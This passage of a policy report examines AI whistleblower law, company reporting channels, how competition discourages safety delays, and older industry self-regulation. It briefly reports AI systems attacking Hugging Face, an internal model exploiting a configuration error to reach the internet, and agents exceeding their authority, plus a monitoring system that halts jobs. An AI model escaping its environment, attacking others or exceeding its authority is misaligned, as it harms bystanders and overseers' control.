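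Democrats then won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse, and Grassley or an ally would have to reintroduce it. The change of majority will not necessarily hurt the bill, since three of its six original Senate sponsors were Democrats.

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, a quicker route because Congress passes that bill every year. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that lawmakers were still negotiating over the bill at the start of December, with a bipartisan push to add restrictions on chip exports. It was not clear whether the whistleblower amendment would survive.

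Another federal bill could weaken the protection that Californians already have. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). SB 53 protects employees who report breaches of such duties. If the Act voided those duties, the San Francisco engineer would lose her best argument, even if the ban on retaliation stayed in place. In November Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the Act, proposed letting states keep stricter laws.

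### Trade secrets

The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. But Anthropic openly supported SB 53, and Transformer found no individual AI company that overtly opposed it.

It is reasonable to worry that a researcher with a grievance could give a rival a valuable training method and call it a safety disclosure. Bullock and Arnold accept this, but think the federal bill addresses it by protecting only reports made to officials or to people inside the company. An official who reads about a training method is much less likely than a competitor to use it in a product.

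Under this solution, the bill leaves out half of what the *Right to Warn* signatories wanted, namely freedom to raise concerns publicly and protection if they published confidential information as a last resort. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent. The EU directive already has a similar rule, and it treats a qualifying report as lawful even if it contains trade secrets.

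American trade secret law, like ordinary whistleblower law, does not protect an employee who reports a danger that breaks no law. Since 2016 it has given immunity to people who confidentially pass a secret to an official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. The federal bill does not clearly close this gap, because it protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, and a company could argue that the employee broke the law by handing over the secret.

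### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

Company policies can cover dangers that the law does not, and they can help an employee sooner than a court can. OpenAI first published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and released a revised version in January 2026, less than two weeks after SB 53 took effect.

OpenAI employees can raise concerns with their manager, human resources, or the compliance or legal teams. They can also use the Integrity Line, a telephone and web service that has taken anonymous reports since April 2024. According to OpenAI (2026), its policy covers concerns about AI safety as well as breaches of law or company rules, and forbids retaliation. The compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and some cases may go to the board's audit committee.

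Transformer criticised the 2024 version for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if a report led to a lawsuit. The legal team still has a role in the revised policy, but the security team's involvement may now worry safety staff more, because its officers questioned the three researchers in the autumn's leak inquiry. An anonymous line offers less protection when few people know about the problem. If three people know that managers shortened a test, an anonymous complaint about it has three possible authors.

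The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires for more capable models, let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the executive in charge of it. It also promised protection from retaliation and a way to take reports to the board. The policy barred Anthropic from using non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. This limit meets the first of the *Right to Warn* demands more directly than OpenAI's general ban on retaliation does. But a channel for reporting breaches of a company's own policy is of little use if the policy is vague, and the company can rewrite the policy.

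The companies also differ on contact with outsiders. OpenAI's policy recognises employees' right to approach government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general, but its confidentiality agreements otherwise forbid revealing trade secrets. OpenAI also limits which employees Apollo Research can question without involving the company, while Anthropic lets its staff talk to METR about most subjects. The engineer with the rushed test could therefore probably raise it with an evaluator more easily at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

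### Why more reports can be a good sign

Executives may fear that a well-used reporting system will make their company look badly run. The best evidence against this is Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), which analysed more than a million internal reports at listed American firms. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs reporting hotlines for other companies.

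Firms whose employees made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in fines and settlements. According to the researchers' summary, a one-standard-deviation increase in reporting, roughly the difference between an average firm and a fairly active one, was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

A company with fewer problems can receive more internal reports if its employees report a larger share of them. Suppose one company has 100 problems and its employees report 10% of them, while another has 40 problems and its employees report 60%. Managers at the first company receive 10 reports and don't know about the other 90 problems, while managers at the second receive 24 reports and don't know about the other 16.

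The study does not prove that reporting systems prevent lawsuits, because well-managed firms may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons. Most hotline reports also concern workplace matters such as harassment or a manager's conduct, rather than dangerous technology. A firm can settle a harassment complaint quietly and cheaply, but resolving a complaint about a rushed safety test may require it to delay a product.

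Still, the finding bears on a demand by AIWI, whose founder, Karl Koch, wants AI companies to publish how often employees use internal channels and what came of the reports. OpenAI had not committed to this when Transformer interviewed him in late 2025. A company that published only the number of reports might look worse than a rival whose employees were too frightened to make any. Outsiders would learn more from the outcomes, particularly how often a report changed a test or a release date, and how many employees who made reports were still at the company a year later.

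## How competition between developers limits reform

Delaying a release is often the most expensive thing a reformer can ask for, because a rival can use the extra weeks to win the company's customers. So executives may refuse to lengthen a test even when they agree it is too short and dread the headlines if anyone finds out.

### The price of a delay

In the earlier model, a company adopts a safeguard if its cost *c* is less than *p* × *L*, the expected loss from leaving it out. Let *d* be the profit the company loses to rivals because the safeguard delays its product. The company now acts only if

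*c* + *d* < *p* × *L*.

In the earlier example, the safeguard cost $10 million and exposure raised the expected loss from $4 million to $20 million, so the reformer won. If the safeguard also delays a release, and the delay costs *d* = $15 million, the full cost is $25 million and the reformer loses again. With these figures, exposure helps only if the delay costs less than $10 million.

The $15 million could arise as follows, again with invented numbers. The safeguard takes a month, during which 10,000 businesses choose an AI supplier. A tenth of them pick a rival because the company's new model is not ready, and each would have brought the company $15,000 in profit.

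How many businesses leave depends first on how close the rivals are, and then on how easily customers can switch. A month's delay gives customers little reason to leave if the best competing model is a year behind, but if it is a week behind, the rival has the best model on the market for most of that month. If long contracts keep all but 5% of customers in place, *d* falls to $7.5 million, the full cost is $17.5 million, and the company adopts the safeguard.

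A company could win some of this money back if buyers could see the safeguard and valued it. If better testing attracted an extra 500 customers, they would bring in $7.5 million. But buyers can rarely tell whether a model had an extra month of testing, so the company loses revenue from the delay without attracting customers through the added safety.

The effect of a disclosure also depends on whether it exposes rivals. A competitor with the same short test but no leak still expects to lose only $4 million by skipping the safeguard, so it has no reason to wait. OSHA's press releases also changed neighbouring workplaces, but those employers, unlike an AI developer's rivals, could expect an inspection. If one story exposed every developer and they all delayed, customers would have no faster developer to switch to, and *d* would be close to zero.

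The extra term helps explain why publicity led OpenAI to end its exit agreements, a change that delayed nothing, but is not known to have restored longer safety tests. Reformers may therefore have more success with safeguards that run alongside development, such as testing early versions of a model while training continues. But the tested version may differ from the one the company releases.

Nobody inside the company knows *d* exactly, because it depends on what rivals are about to do. Executives who want to launch have reason to overestimate it. A safety researcher with full access to test results may have no access to sales forecasts, and so cannot check the estimate used to reject the proposal.

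### A race between teams

How much a company loses by delaying depends on its rivals' choices, which depend in turn on its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) analyzes where this could lead if several teams raced to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team in their model has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins the race. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

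A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε / μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1 / *n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

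*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

and teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skill then counts for more in the race than cutting corners.

The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
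|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row of the table, disaster is least likely when teams know none of the capabilities. When they know all of them, the most capable team wins, but its lead limits how much safety it can choose. At an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of disaster.

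Adding teams can make the race less dangerous. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the most risks, but they are less likely to win when they face more competitors. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five.

The result about information is a reason to doubt that disclosure will help reformers. In this model, all the teams can become less careful when they know how capable their rivals are, and a leak about an unsafe practice often reveals how capable a company's unreleased models are. For example, every rival learned from the Axios story of November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had systems well ahead of their public ones.

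However, Armstrong and colleagues left out customers, courts and employees, so exposure has no way to improve safety in their model. They also assumed that a disaster harms a team just as much whether it or a rival caused it, and that precautions always slow a team down, though some safety work makes a product more reliable. The percentages follow from these assumptions and are not forecasts.

### Journalists without rivals

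Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, reached a much more hopeful result with a model that includes the media but no competing developers. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies. Each round involves one user, one developer, one regulator and one commentator, who may be a journalist.

In the paper's main examples, the developer earns 4 if the user adopts its product and pays 0.5 to make the product safe. A commentator who pays to investigate always finds out whether the product is safe, and users who follow the commentator adopt it only if it is. With these users, a developer earns 3.5 if its product is safe and nothing if it isn't, so developers learn to build safe products even if the regulator does no work.

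Commentators investigate only if they benefit from it. When they gained little reputation from accurate reports and lost little from mistaken ones, investigation collapsed and unsafe development spread.

Balabanova and colleagues also assumed that every user who follows a good commentator avoids the unsafe product. Suppose instead that only a share *a* of customers leave an exposed developer, and that safety costs the developer *d* in profits lost to a rival. A safe developer earns 4 − 0.5 − *d*, and an exposed unsafe one earns 4 × (1 − *a*). Safety pays only if

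4 × *a* > 0.5 + *d*.

Without a rival, the threat of losing just over 12.5% of customers is enough, but if *d* is 1.5, more than half must be ready to leave.

A follow-up by much the same group, *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), modelled the media as the only check on developers and allowed even good reporting to be wrong. Users chose between a careful outlet, which charged them and whose accuracy was usually set at 90%, and a free one that guessed. Developers earned 0.4 when a user adopted their product. Safe development broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25, so losing profit to a rival would lower that limit.

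The outcome also depended on the industry's starting mix of strategies. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes, and 38.6% of them ended with no safe products and no users. In the others, good reporting made products safe, users stopped paying for the reporting because everything seemed safe, unsafe developers came back, and the cycle repeated.

This second model includes only harm to the user, so it fits a health chatbot that gives its customer bad advice better than it fits frontier AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a bystander, while OpenAI's customers elsewhere could keep using its products safely. When the danger falls mainly on other people, even a well-informed customer may have no selfish reason to leave.

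### Car inspections in New York

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied a market where customers gain from a lax check and strangers bear the harm. New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages cannot compete on price, but they can compete by passing cars that should fail. A driver whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year, and might take substantial repair work elsewhere.

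Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million computer-based car tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They counted each garage's rivals within 0.2 miles and controlled for neighbourhood and each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so each rival led a garage to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that should have failed.

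Competition was not randomly assigned, so other differences between neighbourhoods could explain the leniency, but several comparisons suggest that the fear of losing customers was the cause. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Rivals also had almost no effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. The effect appeared mainly among cars built before 2001, whose results were easier to manipulate under the federal rules.

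Garages in their first year responded to each rival about four times as strongly as established garages did. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, may be a parallel. According to AIWI, former employees said its safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. But Anthropic was a newcomer too, and it built its reputation partly on caution, so being new does not determine how a developer behaves.

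In 2010, New York audited every facility at least once and revoked 66 licences. Competition therefore affected results even in a market supervised far more closely than AI developers are. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that carmakers also cheated more on emissions when competition was fiercer.

AI customers differ from these drivers in an important way, because they ask for a capable model soon, not an unsafe one. The missing tests are a side effect of that demand. The garages are still useful evidence for the theoretical model, because competition had little or no effect where customers would not or could not leave.

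### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google began supplying the Pentagon with AI to identify objects in drone footage, through a programme called Project Maven. Some employees objected internally, and in March 2018 Gizmodo made Google's role public. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. Around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract, and Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, published principles that ruled out AI for weapons.

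Exposure of Google's Maven contract gave the employees most of what they asked for, at fairly low cost to the company. Google's cloud chief had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, although leaked emails showed that managers hoped the work would grow to $250 million a year. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued work on Maven. Employees who did not want to build weapons themselves had still succeeded, but those who thought the technology too dangerous for anyone to build had not stopped its development.

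Google removed its weapons pledge in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles by citing a global competition for AI leadership, which they wanted democracies to win. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all opened their models to some defence work. Refusing such work would probably have cost Google more than it did in 2018, when a single small contract was at stake.

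Google's employees had also lost some of their power to resist unpopular decisions. The company had announced about 12,000 job cuts in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley. The pledge lasted more than six years, which is a long time for a concession won through publicity, but it seems to have depended on conditions that employees could not maintain.

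Hassabis and Manyika's argument also extends *d* beyond profit. *AI safety concerns spark researcher-management rift over model risks* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic similarly warn that American restraint could let China overtake the United States. A better estimate of lost sales would hardly help an employee answer this argument. If executives count a possible national defeat among the harms of delay, almost no ordinary safeguard will seem worth the delay.

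### Shorter tests and weaker promises

In April 2025, insiders told the Financial Times that competitive pressure had led OpenAI to shorten its safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4, which came out in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The company replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests can cover a lot in a day, but they may still miss dangers that human testers need months to find.

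Four days after the story, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards for dangerous capabilities. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised not to meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

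OpenAI had presumably drafted the clause long before the story appeared, so the story is unlikely to have prompted it. But the company still included it despite the publicity. A sensible argument for the clause is that one company's restraint prevents less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model.

The clause still weakens a reformer who wants to keep a safeguard. Under a fixed rule, the reformer only has to show that the company is about to break it. Under the new rule, managers can reply that a rival has changed the situation, and they and the reformer must then argue about the rival's safeguards, which nobody at OpenAI can inspect properly. The clause also weakens the reformer's legal position under California's SB 53, because an adjustment that the framework allows is not a breach that an employee can report.

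In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's earlier commitment to pause if it could not make a more capable model safe enough. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that promises binding only Anthropic made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

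This is close to the rule in Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading team can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. It is also a better test of competition's effect than Google's reversal, because Anthropic's leaders kept warning about the danger but concluded that stopping on their own would not reduce it.

In return for the loss of the old commitment, reformers at Anthropic got a new policy that requires regular reports on the risks of the company's models and a public roadmap of safety goals. Employees can cite the reports as evidence, and outside evaluators can check them. The reports may make the company more likely to listen to reformers, but the old commitment, if honoured, could have stopped a training run.

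### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits, although the Pentagon was threatening to leave as a customer. Their contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the military from using Anthropic's Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. According to AIWI, a senior official threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which could have driven away other firms that worked for the military. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

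Anthropic refused, and on February 27 the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sam Altman said the agreement kept similar limits on surveillance and weapons, but critics doubted that its wording would secure them. A few days later he admitted the deal had looked opportunistic, and OpenAI added stricter language on surveillance.

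Here *d* was unusually visible, because the customer stated its demand and a competitor took the work the same day. Employees at Google and OpenAI had tried to prevent this with their February letter, in which they backed Anthropic's limits and asked their own companies to keep to them. The letter did not stop OpenAI from signing. It may have contributed to the stricter wording, though that change required little of OpenAI.

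Anthropic could also afford the loss more easily than a pause in training. It reported annualized revenue of about $14 billion that month, so the contract was small, although the label threatened much more. The public could see what the company had refused to do, and within a day Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. By contrast, few buyers would have noticed an extra month of testing. The dispute concerned military use rather than an exposed unsafe practice, but it suggests that a company can recover part of *d* if its restraint is easy to see.

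### The pauses of 2026

Developers sometimes adopt costly safeguards despite competition, including pauses in training their best models. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

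Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after an internal system exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. On September 28, OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These decisions must have hurt the company somewhat, but perhaps less than they seem to have. OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1. Customers who had expected a new model in October therefore waited only a few weeks.

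According to The New Voice of Ukraine, Anthropic and Meta also reported autonomous attacks by their own systems after the one on Hugging Face. Anthropic paused some of its training, which left it less able to take full advantage of a delay at OpenAI in August. The extended model predicts that reformers will do best when, as here, the same problem has slowed several companies at once.

OpenAI also adopted safeguards that let training continue. It built a system called Control Room, which tracks the computing jobs that models run inside the company and can quickly stop them when it detects a threat, according to Inc. Russia. This reduces the need for staff to stop every job when one is dangerous.

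### Exposure, danger or legal risk

The pauses followed an accident, a scandal and several official inquiries, any of which could have persuaded executives to accept a delay. The timing of the September pause helps somewhat to separate these possible causes. OpenAI says the pause began on September 20, the day its system reached the internet, and it told the public about the incident several days later, so publicity about the incident cannot have triggered the pause. But executives may have expected the news to come out, and they already knew how outsiders had reacted to the attack on Hugging Face.

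The danger to the company itself probably mattered more than in most disputes over testing. A model that escapes its test environment can damage its developer's own systems, and the Hugging Face episode had led to a compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company suffers such a loss whether or not a journalist finds out, so it raises *p* × *L* directly. Executives who have just seen it happen no longer need to take a safety researcher's word for the risk.

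Before the attack, two employees warned about poor monitoring, and executives reportedly responded by pointing to the launch schedule. Afterwards, the company accepted pauses that delayed its work by weeks. The attack had confirmed the employees' warning, but it had also become public, so it is unclear from this change whether the confirmation or the publicity mattered more.

Legal risk is just as hard to separate from exposure. Breaking into another company's servers can lead to lawsuits and investigations, and by the end of September the Federal Trade Commission was examining several AI developers. Officials could act on the attack partly because Hugging Face had announced it. SB 53 may have given OpenAI another reason to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, since releasing a model that failed the safety criteria in OpenAI's published framework could have broken the law. But the maximum penalty is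 $1 million per violation, which is small for a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

Shelving GPT-6.1 also has a commercial explanation. A business that lets an AI agent into its accounts would quickly notice if the agent exceeded its authority, and might sue or leave. The safety problem was therefore also a product defect, and releasing the model on time could have lost more customers than delaying it. Reformers are in a much weaker position when a product works well for its customers but endangers other people.

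The accident seems the most likely trigger for the pauses, while exposure and legal risk probably made them harder to end early. Delays without an accident would be better evidence that safety staff can overcome competition. The closest examples are the two delays that Zico Kolter's committee had requested by May 2026, before the summer's attacks, but outsiders cannot tell how much they hurt OpenAI.

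Both companies now say they will accept such costs. Anthropic told Axios it may slow down or hold back a model even when this is expensive, according to Business Today's *Stop training new models*. After the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised not to speed up training until he was confident enough in the safety of its models. Employees have reason to wait for evidence, since Anthropic withdrew a more precise promise in February. It would be convincing if a company delayed a model over a danger customers cannot see while a rival with an equally good model kept releasing new ones.

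On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them, Exame reports. He wanted the largest developers to agree on the limit in advance, because a company that stops at the same point as its rivals loses far fewer customers to them.

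## When exposure leads rivals to adopt common standards

A reformer whose company fears losing customers during a delay has a better chance if rivals have to wait too. In the earlier example, a company refused a $10 million safeguard that would have prevented $20 million in expected losses, because the delay would also have cost it *d* = $15 million in profit lost to rivals. If every rival adopts the same safeguard at the same time, *d* falls towards zero, and reformers at all of the companies can persuade them to adopt a safeguard that each would have refused to adopt alone.

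### How many rivals have to agree

Suppose five developers have these figures. Each customer has one fixed second choice, and these choices are spread evenly over the other four developers, so a company that delays loses customers only to rivals that don't. With two such holdouts, *d* would be $7.5 million and the full cost $17.5 million, so the safeguard would still pay. With three, the full cost would be $21.25 million, and the reformer would lose again.

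If customers buy from whichever company is ready first, a single holdout keeps *d* at $15 million for everybody else. The holdout gains the $15 million that each of the four others loses, or $60 million in total. It also saves the $10 million and accepts the $20 million in expected losses, so it ends up $50 million better off than if it had waited with the rest. An agreement can therefore fail even if every company would prefer that they all wait.

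A penalty can preserve the agreement, but it has to be large. If inspectors would catch the holdout half the time, deterring it would take a penalty of more than $100 million, which is a hundred times the maximum for one violation of California's SB 53.

### Shared reputation

Companies may also want their rivals to behave safely because they share a reputation. Suppose a careless developer has a 10% chance of an accident that would cost each of its rivals $50 million in new regulation and lost trust. Each rival then expects to lose $5 million, and should be willing to pay up to that much to get the careless company to change. But each would rather let another company pay, and an executive who criticises a competitor's safety looks self-serving. An organisation that collects dues from all the companies and inspects them itself can solve both problems.

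There is good evidence that damage to one company's reputation can spread to its rivals. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one American chemical company lowered the share prices of others in the industry.

A developer can also benefit from a rival's disgrace if customers switch to its product. When OpenAI took the Pentagon work that Anthropic had refused, for example, customers downloaded Claude in large numbers. But the developer loses if legislators respond with rules for every company. Shared reputation therefore gives developers a stronger reason to police rivals when outsiders cannot tell the companies apart, or when a regulator treats them all alike.

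In three older industries, a scandal or accident led competitors or peers to adopt common standards, with very different results.

| | Medical schools, 1910 | US nuclear utilities, 1979 | US chemical companies, 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose failings became public | 155 schools, each by name | One utility, its reactor's manufacturer and the regulator | Union Carbide, whose Indian subsidiary ran the plant |
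| Who enforced the standard | State licensing boards, and foundations that chose which schools to fund | An industry institute, an insurer and the federal regulator | A trade association that at first had no real penalties |
| Who could defect | Schools in states that still licensed their graduates | Almost nobody who wanted to run a reactor | Members that ignored the codes, and companies that never joined |

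### The Flexner report

Many American medical schools in the early 1900s were small businesses that depended on students' fees. A school that required applicants to have some college education and paid for laboratories risked losing students to a nearby school with lower standards, so reformers inside the schools faced a version of *d*.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the main organisation of American doctors, set up a Council on Medical Education in 1904 to raise standards. The council inspected 160 medical schools and judged only 82 acceptable. It did not publish the individual ratings, partly because professional etiquette discouraged doctors from attacking one another in public.

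In December 1908 the Council's leaders asked for help from Henry Pritchett, president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching. He agreed to pay for a separate survey. The two sides decided that the report should mention the Council no more than any other source, to avoid accusations of partiality. Pritchett hired Abraham Flexner, a former headmaster with no medical training. Flexner visited 155 schools in the United States and Canada, often with the Council's secretary, and in 1910 he published a blunt description of each one. He wanted to reduce the number of American schools to 31.

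Reformers in the AMA had arranged for an outsider to disclose what they already knew. Flexner's report was less independent than it looked, but it publicized the weak schools' condition in a way the Council could not.

The United States had 162 medical schools in 1906, 131 in 1910 and 85 in 1920. The decline began before Flexner's visits, so he probably sped it up rather than started it. State licensing boards enforced the new standard by increasingly refusing graduates of the schools that the Council rated lowest, which made it hard for those schools to attract students. Foundations, above all the Rockefellers' General Education Board, gave large sums to the stronger schools, which helped them pay to meet the new standard.

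The closures did lasting harm to Black medical education. Seven Black medical schools were open when Flexner made his survey. He recommended keeping two, Howard and Meharry, and the other five had closed by 1923. Most white schools admitted few or no Black students. Kendall Campbell and colleagues (2020) estimated that the five schools would have trained about 27,800 more doctors by 2019 if they had stayed open and grown steadily. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, but the loss was clearly large.

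A uniform standard is much easier for a rich school to meet. The doctors who set this standard also had little reason to worry about schools that couldn't meet it, since many local medical societies excluded Black physicians, and fewer graduates meant less competition for practicing doctors.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built the reactor, had warned in internal memos in early 1978 that operators might turn off emergency cooling too soon, as operators at an Ohio plant had done the year before. The company did not pass his advice on to its customers before the accident, and the operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake.

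The 1979 Three Mile Island accident had consequences for the whole American nuclear industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had other utilities shut down reactors from the same manufacturer so that they could be modified, and it stopped issuing new operating licences for most of a year. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. By December the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined.

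The political scientist Joseph Rees described how INPO worked in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident anywhere could ruin them all. INPO sent teams, including experienced staff from other utilities, to watch a plant at work for about two weeks and then grade it. At an annual meeting, INPO's president showed the chief executives how all the plants had done, so the head of the worst one sat among peers who could lose their own reactors if his had an accident. INPO also circulated reports of faults and near misses, so a warning like Dunn's could reach other plants without his employer's sales department deciding whether to send it.

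Utilities faced financial and legal pressure as well as embarrassment. Their mutual insurer required INPO membership and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums, and the NRC could close a plant.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that peer pressure worked much better once the regulator had acted. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after receiving a report that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the utility's directors hard, and the utility's top executives left the following year.

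Emergency shutdowns, a rough sign of how often something goes wrong, fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. The NRC tightened its own rules over the same period, so the decline can't be credited to INPO alone.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also helped reformers inside utilities. Utilities lent it employees for a year or two, and those employees came back having seen how better plants operated. A safety manager could cite an INPO finding that the chief executive would have to explain to his peers. INPO kept its reports confidential, which made staff more willing to talk to inspectors but prevented the public from checking the results. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withhold INPO reports from a public interest group.

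AI companies would find INPO's peer inspections harder to copy. Most American utilities in 1979 were local monopolies whose state regulators usually let them pass costs on to customers. Their *d* was close to zero before INPO existed, and they had few secrets to protect from visiting engineers. An AI company that let a competitor's staff inspect its training would give away valuable information.

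### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a toxic gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded with a programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as pollution and accident prevention, and they reported their own progress. In its first decade the American programme did not require outside inspections, and the association expelled no one for ignoring the codes.

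*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members' and non-members' plants from 1987 to 1996, controlling for size and type of production. Members' plants improved more slowly. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector had also been more likely to join, which suggests that some joined to improve their reputations. This looks very much like symbolic compliance by a whole industry.

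Later research by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger found mixed results. One 2013 paper found that membership raised plants' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%, while another found that it reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. A possible explanation is that accidents destroy a company's own equipment and injure its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Voluntary standards may work fairly well where companies are already harmed by their own carelessness. If so, AI developers would be more likely to keep a common rule against models escaping into the developers' own systems than one about dangers to people outside the company.

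Barnett and King also found that, after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company hurt the others' share prices less. The programme therefore gave companies some of the benefits of a better reputation whether or not they had cut their emissions. Companies that share a reputation can be led to police one another, but advertising a joint code costs less. The American association later began requiring members to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

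### Rival researchers and Grok 4

Researchers at two rival companies criticized xAI in July 2025 over its release of Grok 4. Days after its chatbot had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", xAI released the new model without a system card, the report on a model's safety tests that large developers usually provide. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called this "completely irresponsible" and said he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called xAI's failure to report on safety reckless.

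The critics' industry had an imperfect record, as Google and OpenAI had both released models before publishing the accompanying reports (Fortune, 2025). But most large developers did publish something, so xAI was breaking a recognisable custom.

About six weeks after releasing Grok 4, xAI published a revised risk management policy and a model card with test results on subjects such as dishonesty and dangerous biological knowledge. The criticism probably contributed to this, but xAI had other reasons to publish that summer. It had already missed its own May deadline for finishing the policy, and new European duties for general-purpose models had just taken effect.

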